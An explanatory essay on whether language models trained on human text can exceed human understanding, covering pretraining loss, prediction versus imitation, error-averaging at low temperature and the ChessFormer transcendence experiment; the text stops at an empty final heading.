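# Can AI Trained on Human Text Surpass Human Understanding?

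## What is being asked, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers train it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, nearly all of it written by people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all first trained this way.

That raises two questions, which people often confuse. One is whether reading so much gives a model a deeper understanding of the world than a person has. The other is whether learning from human-made material limits what a model can do, so that progress must stop near the human level unless AI systems begin to teach each other. Answering one doesn't settle the other. A model might understand medicine better than any single doctor, having read the work of thousands, and still be unable to add to what doctors collectively know. And a machine can beat every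 human at a task without anything most people would call understanding, as a pocket calculator does at long division.

### Prediction and how to score it

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program calculates a penalty based on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then shifts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It then moves forward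 one token, using the real text and ignoring the model's guess, and repeats the process. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. The result of pretraining is called a base model.

The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average over all $T$ tokens in a text is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

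Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle" and goes on with three more tokens, to which a model gave these probabilities.

| Token that came next | Probability given | Penalty ($-\ln p$) |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| stove | 0.125 | 2.08 |

The penalties add up to 4.16, so the loss is 1.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is exactly 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.61 and a perplexity of about 1.8. If the original model had given "stove" a probability of only 0.001, that one token would have raised the perplexity from 4 to 20. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so published figures are hard to compare between models that cut it differently.

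A base model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which a judge, usually a person, has marked the better one. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from a human judge or from a verifier, an automatic procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that grades answers. Synthetic data is training material that a model wrote. RL is similar to generating synthetic data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes RL as a way of manufacturing data, since developers use computing power to find the model's successful attempts and then train the model on them.

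According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used. A limit on pure text prediction may therefore not apply to the systems people use.

### How much a model reads

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years, at sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He writes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion would be 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. His description of the gap as "close to a million fold" would require a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens, near the top of his range.

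Most leading developers do not publish how many tokens they train their models on, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models, which is 165,000 times Patel's human total.

The human figure is less certain, though other estimates are close to it. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that young children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and Patel's rate is at the top of that range. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million words for someone of college age. Converted to tokens, that figure lowers the DeepSeek ratio to about 70,000. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early childhood with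 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, again a factor of roughly 100,000. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) equates the 9 trillion tokens used to train one small open model with more than 820,000 years of a child's listening.

This comparison may be unfair, because people meet words along with faces, objects and consequences, while a language model in pretraining gets only text. Patel estimates that counting everything the senses take in would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the DeepSeek ratio falls to 330. He answers that people who cannot see or hear are no less intelligent, so the extra sensory data can't explain the difference. Another objection is that evolution already pretrained us. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the contents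 of a model that fills terabytes. That seems right about knowledge, but evolution may still have supplied a very good way of learning, which takes much less space to store. Patel himself thinks something like this happened.

The ratio can support opposite conclusions, because a model has been trained on far more of the written record than any person has read, but it also needs vastly more text than a child does to become competent. The second point is about sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Sample efficiency also affects how soon the supply of text becomes a problem.

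Frank measured part of this difference. He fitted an exponent to the recorded vocabulary growth of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. An exponent of 1 would mean that a word heard at age three contributes as much to learning as a word heard at age one, and a higher exponent means that later experience counts for more. The children's exponents averaged between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child needs only a handful of mentions to learn "ibex". Frank then trained GPT-2 models, which are small by today's standards, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. The models' exponents clustered around 1.

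So children get better at learning words as they go, and these models did not. The evidence relies on parents' reports, which also reflect children getting better at talking, and it is a weak guide to how a much larger, fully trained model handles a new word explained in its prompt. But it is a good reason not to judge how deeply a model understands directly from how many tokens it has read.

### Four claims about a ceiling

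In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue forcefully that learning from people imposes a ceiling on AI. Silver formerly headed reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Sutton helped found the field. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They argue that the best sources of human data are nearly used up, and that existing text cannot contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs because these lie beyond what people currently understand. They say that rewarding a model according to human judgments also imposes "an impenetrable ceiling", because the model cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate.

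In their best illustration, a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might appeal to God. People got past those ideas by testing them against the world. A model that couldn't do this, however sophisticated, would be an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver and Sutton expect AI to surpass people by learning from its own experience, and both now have companies built on that idea. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to learn beyond the limits of human-generated data, according to its British government backer, Sovereign AI (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the pair consider synthetic data, or text that models write for other models, "a big mistake". Elon Musk shares the worry about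 the supply of human data but disagrees about synthetic data. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI training had "exhausted" the sum of human knowledge and would have to continue on synthetic data.

They may not mean the same thing by "ceiling". People use the word for at least four claims, and each can be false while others are true.

The best-author limit is the claim that a model cannot do any task better than the best human whose work on that task was in its training data. This would be false for MMLU, a test of 15,908 questions in 57 areas including medicine, law and mathematics, if a model outscored every specialist on the whole test. A model could do so just by recalling what specialists in each area had written.

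A weaker and more plausible claim is the pooled-knowledge limit, which says that a model can reach only what could be assembled from all human writings taken together. A model that controls laboratory equipment could measure the melting point of a compound nobody has made before and get a number that is in no book. But any competent technician could have taken the same measurement, so the model would not have outdone any author. The limit's strength also depends on what "assembled" means. If it covers every conclusion that follows logically from published statements, then every theorem provable from published axioms counts as pooled human knowledge, and the limit rules out almost nothing in mathematics.

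The supply limit concerns the pace of progress, which slows or stops when new human text runs out. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that language-model training sets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that models would be using roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. But a shortage of human examples need not stop a system that can make and check its own. Silver and Sutton report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems whose solutions human experts could still judge.

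Under the remaining limit, the checker limit, progress stops where humans can no longer tell better work from worse. That point can be above the best human performance, because judging work is often easier than doing it. Forethought, a research organisation, uses this difference to argue that people can already build training tasks too hard for them to solve. The limit does not apply where something other than a person can judge the work. For example, a test suite can grade a program too long for any reviewer to read, and training can keep improving the program even if all its techniques come from public code.

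Sometimes several of these limits are absent at once. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess and Go without human games or human judges. It played against itself, the rules of the game determined the winner, and it found strategies new to human players. Most of what people write about is open-ended, and Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this kind did not progress from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended ones.

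### What deeper understanding could mean

Arguments about whether a machine "really" understands tend to go nowhere unless someone says what would count as evidence. At least four things could.

Better prediction is the easiest to measure, since the loss already measures it. Jurafsky and Martin show why prediction might be related to understanding. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it needs a fact about literature. The score also has no natural stopping point at the human level. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people sometimes record things they could not have predicted themselves. The weakness of the measure is that it rewards anything that helps predict the next token, including learning to follow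 "The professor said that" with "he", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples.

A teacher would more likely ask for correct answers in unfamiliar cases. It is hard to make sure the cases are unfamiliar to a model, because if a question and its answer were in the training data, the model may only be reproducing the answer. Results on such tests are also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that they do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A model's success on one new problem is therefore weaker evidence that it can solve similar problems than a person's success would be.

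Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers. Suppose a model was trained only on written records of chess games. Researchers can search these numbers for the positions of the pieces, change them to move a bishop, and see whether the predicted moves change to suit the new position. If they do, the model has an internal representation of the board that the text describes, and uses it to predict moves. This result would not establish that language models have a similar representation of more complex subjects, such as the economy.

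The most demanding test of understanding is to produce a new result that survives checking, such as a proof that passes a proof checker or a predicted drug effect that is confirmed in a trial. A system cannot do this from memory alone, but it can sometimes succeed through a long blind search with a good verifier, so success does not by itself show how much the system understood. Failure is even less informative, since most good physics teachers understand physics without having discovered any.

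## Why predicting text is not the same as imitating its authors

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It never compares the model's writing with a person's, and a person can easily write a token that nobody could have predicted. This makes pretraining different from learning to imitate human writers, though people often describe it that way, and an imitator seems unlikely to outdo whatever it copies. How much the difference matters depends on what a model would need to be able to do to reach the lowest possible loss, and on how close training gets to that loss.

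### What sets the lowest possible loss

Let $p(x)$ be the true frequency with which token $x$ follows a given passage, and $q(x)$ the probability a model gives it. The expected loss is the average of $-\ln q(x)$ over the tokens as they really occur. Since $-\ln q = -\ln p + \ln(p/q)$, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

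The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, because $\ln z \le z-1$ implies that its negative, the sum of $p\ln(q/p)$, is at most the sum of $q-p$, which is zero. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the entropy as the loss of an ideal predictor, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that it is a property of the data, not the model.

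Suppose 70 percent of writers answer a certain question with "A" and 30 percent with "B". A model that gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, which equals the entropy of the answers, so no model can do better on average. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69. One that puts 99 percent on B has a loss of 3.23, even if B is the right answer.

The entropy term does not measure how clever the writers are. A physicist recording the rolls of a fair die produces text with an entropy of $\ln 6$, or about 1.79 nats, per roll, while a child copying out the digits of pi produces text with zero entropy once it is clear that the number is pi.

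Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for ordinary English. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated it by having people guess the next letter of a text, and thought that context beyond about 100 characters hardly helped. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated the test with four open models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). On web text, the loss per character was still falling after 10,000 characters of context, though on poems it seemed to level off. The usual way to estimate the lowest possible loss is to fit a curve to the losses of many models and extrapolate to unlimited size and data, as *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) did. A recent working value is 0.593 bits per byte, compared with 0.638 for the best base model measured in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026).

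The decomposition does not establish a human ceiling, even though the lowest loss belongs to a model that matches the distribution of human text exactly. Such a model has to match the frequencies of what comes next after every passage, including passages whose continuation the author already knew before starting to write. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes and rejects the argument that a perfect model would write just as people do and no better.

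### Texts whose next word no author worked out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the best-known case that predicting text differs from imitating its writers in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whatever produced the text, so predicting all the text on the internet could take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. He also argues that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic example of it.

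His example is a list where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. An author can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a reader who has reached "8,633 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. If the smaller prime always comes first, the entropy of what follows is zero, so a model can reach the minimum loss only by factoring perfectly. A model that narrowed the smaller factor only to the 21 two-digit primes, and gave each equal probability, would have a loss of $\ln 21$, or about 3.04, on that factor. A model writing such a list from scratch could also pick the primes first, but it can't do so when it is given the product.

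Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to succeed with large primes, and in that case the entropy is a misleading guide to the loss a real predictor can achieve. Finzi and colleagues give the example of pseudorandom number generators, whose output is completely determined by a short seed but looks random to anyone with limited computing power and no seed. So in practice, a model may be unable to close part of the gap between its loss and the entropy.

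A record of share prices fails in nearly the opposite way. Typing it in takes no skill, but the next price depends on thousands of traders and on news that hasn't happened yet. Most of the record is unpredictable, so even the lowest achievable loss is high. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall, the loss for predicting its direction is 0.693. A predictor that was right 55 percent of the time, and gave each guess a 55 percent probability, would have a loss of 0.688. That edge could make a trader rich, but it lowers the loss by only 0.005.

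Experimental results fall somewhere between the two. Authors know their results when they write them up, but they learned them from the experiment and may not have expected them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never discovered the laws of its motion. A model trained to predict his next entry would do better the more of those laws it captured. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes doctors writing up patients with a disease they don't understand. Predicting the next symptom requires something like a theory of the disease.

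Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, generalised the idea in a 2023 interview with Patel. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led someone to write it, including the writer's thoughts and feelings. He had earlier given the example of a murder mystery that names the killer near the end. A model that predicts the name must have inferred it from the clues, but the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues.

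Finzi and colleagues built small versions of the murder mystery. In one, a program took 32 random bits and applied four steps of a simple rule that updates each bit based on its neighbours. A language model saw the input with some bits hidden and had to predict the output. It reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if the model were trying every possibility and discarding those that didn't fit. In the other, the model saw sequences of eight symbols along with part of the table of probabilities that generated them. It learned to use the part it had and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. The data were artificial, but the experiments show that a model trained to predict data can learn a method that wasn't used to produce it.

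The most striking evidence from real science is in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), which paired recent journal abstracts with altered versions reporting a different outcome. The version with the lower perplexity counted as a model's choice. On average, the models chose the real result 81.4 percent of the time, while 171 neuroscientists chose it 63.4 percent of the time. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2 percent.

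The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods, so they weren't just relying on awkward wording. They also didn't seem to be copying expert judgment. The test items that were hard for experts were only weakly related to those that were hard for models (a correlation of 0.15), while different models had trouble with similar items (0.75). *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text, which no author writes or reads, also excelled at the test.

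Models did less well on a harder test, which required them to forecast experiments rather than choose between two finished abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, with some questions requiring a number or an explanation instead of a choice. The models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20 percent. The experts were much better at telling which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. The best models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current.

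### People and models at the same task

In 2022, it was still unclear whether people or language models were better at predicting tokens. A widely cited comparison gave humans a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 20.5 (lower is better). In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that the human figure was extrapolated from people's ratings of how human some sentences sounded, and they ran two direct tests instead.

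In the first, 60 people read random web pages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the real one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. The unfamiliar way models cut up text may have hurt the players, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

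Accuracy leaves out most of what the loss measures, and nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in the second test, 54 people saw two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and chose from 11 options for the probability that the first was real. The researchers estimated human perplexity from 1,640 comparisons, and it was worse than that of GPT-2 models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The estimate is shaky because it covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, while the method heavily penalizes poor calibration.

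GPT-2 predicted text better than people do, although it wrote much less coherently. This is probably the clearest evidence that prediction and imitation are different skills. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, using many details that don't affect how well a text reads.

Later work has mostly come from psychologists who wanted to use language models as stand-ins for human readers. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) describe how, for years, models that predicted text better also gave a better account of which words slow readers down. From around 2022, further improvement made the match worse, because the models had become much better than readers at predicting the next word. Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to memory.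 Many readers couldn't complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", and no reader has perfect recall of the thousands of words before the current one.

The models have moved away from people in some respects but not all. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with guesses from at least 100 people for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. The larger models ranked people's answers more accurately, but where three quarters of people gave the same word, even the best-matching model gave it a probability of only about a quarter. These guesses can't settle how people handle unlikely words because, as *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes, rare answers hardly appear in a sample of ordinary size.

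If memory explains most of the models' lead over people at prediction, that lead is weaker evidence of insight than it sounds. Recalling "Tupelo" and working out who the murderer is both lower the loss, but ordinary text contains many more chances to recall a fact than to make that kind of inference.

### What training actually finds

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that it was a "naked mathematical truth" that the task of GPTs is harder than being an actual human. Some readers accepted that the task leaves room for better-than-human performance but objected that this is true of nearly every task, including computing digits of pi. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that, at the level where a model predicts tokens, people are also predictors, of their next sensory input. Human intelligence is nonetheless limited. We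 can infer from the lowest possible loss what training would reward, but very little about what a particular model will learn.

Multiplication shows how wide that gap can be. To get a middle digit of the product of two four-digit numbers, a model has to add several products of single digits to a carry from the digits to the right. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on such problems and their answers, and it got fewer than 1 percent right. It learned the digits at either end but failed to learn the middle ones. A larger model with 12 layers did no better. However, the paper cites other work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95 percent.

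They then trained a two-layer model on examples that included the intermediate steps, and gradually removed those steps until only the question and answer remained. It got every problem right. A network of that size could therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training didn't find it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to writing the digits in a single line, and reports that 321 parameters are enough if the digits are laid out in a grid. That makes the failure look less like a basic limit of neural networks, but most of the text that models learn from comes in a single line.

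Yudkowsky also points out that a person may take an hour over a verse that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each. He offers this as a reason why the task is so hard, but it is also a reason to expect models to fall short of it. Training does little to favour an ability that barely reduces the loss, either because it improves predictions of only a few tokens in a billion or because it improves them as slightly as the share-price forecaster did. In a later interview with Patel, Sutskever was more cautious and suggested that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better on evaluations than in actual use.

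### Learning people's mistakes along with their knowledge

The loss also rewards a model for repeating people's mistakes. If B is the correct answer in the earlier example, the loss-minimising model still gives A a probability of 0.7, so it will be wrong seven times in ten if it samples from those probabilities. Always choosing the most likely answer helps when people's errors are scattered, but here it would make the model wrong every time.

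Yudkowsky replies that a model can predict an error without being prone to it. A pupil who forgets to carry might write 47 + 38 = 75. A model that has seen the pupil's earlier sums should predict 75, but may still be able to get 85 in another context. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays you so well that she makes your mistakes, without being as error-prone as you are. This shows only that a model could have the right answer. It may not, because the easiest way to predict the pupil may be to learn only the pupil's faulty method.

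Even when the model has the better answer, its output doesn't fully reflect it. A prompt can sometimes correct this, because the model's probabilities depend on the passage so far. Suppose a fifth of the people who answer the question are specialists, who are right 90 percent of the time, and the others are right 15 percent of the time. Together they are right 30 percent of the time, as before. If the prompt makes clear that a specialist is answering, the same model should give B a probability of 0.9, with no further training.

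Sutskever proposed going further and asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that person's insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He said a model that had learned how people's characteristics shape what they do could extrapolate to a combination of characteristics it had never seen, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But the training text already contains plenty of imaginary geniuses, and ordinary people wrote their lines. A model could follow the prompt faithfully by writing what a novelist would have a genius say. Prompting seems most reliable when the training text includes real examples of the better answer, marked in some way as better.

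Further training can change the probabilities. Developers can reward B, so that the model gives it even when the prompt resembles text in which most people said A. Sutskever explained that the usual method at the time of the interview was to train a separate reward function on people's judgments, then use it for most of the model's further training. If the judges also believe A, this method will reinforce the mistake, whereas a verifier that can check the answer doesn't have that bias. Training for conversation can also make a model worse at prediction. Luo and colleagues found that chat versions of models were worse than their base models at picking out real neuroscience results.

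## Averaging out authors' errors and choosing among specialists

Suppose 70 percent of writers get a question wrong, but in so many different ways that the correct answer, which the other 30 percent give, is still the most common one. A model that always picks the most likely answer will always get this question right, though any one writer would probably get it wrong. This method doesn't help when most writers make the same mistake.

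In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can do better than every person it learned from, which they call transcendence.

### Why matching the average is not enough

Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that author $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $R(f_i)$ be that author's average score on a test. (The paper calls the authors "experts", however weak they are.) A trained model $\hat f$ shows transcendence if

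$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model has to beat the best author on the whole test, but not the best author on each question.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it, and that every author is equally likely to have answered any given question. Minimising the loss then makes the model's probabilities equal to the average of the authors' probabilities. That makes its score an average too:

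$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three authors are right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the model is right 60 percent of the time. It has already reached the lowest possible loss, so more training can't help.

What can help is changing how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random the picks are. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

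$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.66, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.99. At temperatures close to zero, the program always picks the most likely answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always picking the most likely answer would beat the best author. They compare this to a majority vote, although the winning answer only has to be the most common and doesn't have to be any author's favourite. Suppose two authors each play the right chess move 45 percent of the time and one particular bad move 55 percent of the time, but their bad moves are different. Averaged across both authors, the right move gets 45 percent and each bad move gets 27.5 percent.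 At low temperature the model therefore always plays the right move, even though both authors usually miss it.

A model can average out errors even when all its data comes from one author. If a bookkeeper adds correctly 95 percent of the time and otherwise writes down a random number, a model trained on those sums and sampled at low temperature could add correctly every time.

### What happens when authors share errors

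Suppose 101 authors answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,101-j} \approx 0.98$$

A model that copied their proportions would be right about 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98 percent at near zero. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as the basis for letting several AI systems vote. The theorem guarantees the gain only if errors are independent.

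If all the authors learned from the same textbook, which is right on 60 percent of questions, each author is still right 60 percent of the time. But they are always right or wrong together, so the vote is also right 60 percent of the time. In a milder case, three quarters of the questions are ordinary, and each author gets 75 percent of them right. The rest are misleading, and each author gets only 15 percent of them right, so each author's average is again 60 percent.

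| Number of authors | Vote right, independent errors | Vote right, a quarter of questions misleading | Vote right, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 72% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 60% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 75% | 60% |

In the milder case, a larger crowd becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary questions and almost certain to be wrong on misleading ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the crowd grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that a shared cause has pushed individual accuracy below one half. Shared errors that never push accuracy that low only slow the crowd's improvement. The paper also gives a formula for the effective size of a crowd, judged by how much its vote share varies: $n$ voters with correlation $\gamma$ between them are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent voters. At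 a correlation of 0.1, 101 authors are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no crowd is equivalent to more than ten.

Shared errors can be very common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions and found that, when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent and the best single model 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper attributes the majority vote's lower score to the shared errors, though the weaker models' votes probably lowered it too. The voters were models rather than human authors, and they had presumably learned from much of the same text.

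Ordinary writing adds another problem, because the program picks tokens rather than meanings. If 60 percent of writers give the correct answer in three equally common wordings, and the other 40 percent give a wrong answer in identical words, the most likely wording is the wrong one. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it isn't evidence of transcendence, because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

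### The chess experiment

Chess is a good test of transcendence because ratings measure skill fairly precisely. The idea for the experiment came from Maia, a family of programs that learned to predict the moves of human players at particular levels. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues noted that each version played better than the people it had learned from. They compared the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, put that version's rating at about 1500, roughly that of the average player on the chess site Lichess.

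To test this, Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained 50-million-parameter models, each only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models, called ChessFormers, learned to predict each game's written record one character at a time. They were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and they were trained without self-play or a reward for winning. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

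At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, gains of about 500 and 200 points. The ratings of the Stockfish levels were uncertain by roughly 50 points, far too little to explain these gains. ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed the players it had learned from.

The gain seems to have come mostly from avoiding serious blunders. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at low temperature and sampled 100 alternatives to each of its moves at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose the queen. If different players blunder in different positions, the most likely move in each position will usually avoid the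 blunder.

"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Models That Train Them" attributes the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. On this account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The 1500-rated player is more likely to lack some knowledge that the 2000-rated player has. To check the explanation, the researchers measured the entropy of the moves people chose in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. The choices were most varied in the games capped at 1000 and least varied in those capped at 1500.

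That fits their account, but the evidence is weak. It comes from three datasets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. Players who choose different moves also aren't necessarily making different mistakes, since a position can have several good moves. None of the three models reached a rating much above 1500, which might be the limit for such a small network when it isn't given the board position.

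A later comparison makes that last explanation less likely. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) matched his own chess model against several others, restricting every program to legal moves. His model outplayed ChessFormer 1500 by 363 rating points, but it outplayed Chess-GPT by only 166. Chess-GPT is the same size as ChessFormer 1500 and also reads games one character at a time. So a network of that size can apparently play much better than ChessFormer 1500 did, though training differences other than the rating cap may explain some of the gap.

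Other evidence from Maia shows that the vote stops helping because players often make the same mistakes. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reported that when a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. It couldn't have done so if blunders were random. Anderson and colleagues describe a position in which, according to the Maia models, people keep playing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500, so a committee of weaker players would vote for it.

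### Learning from the right specialists

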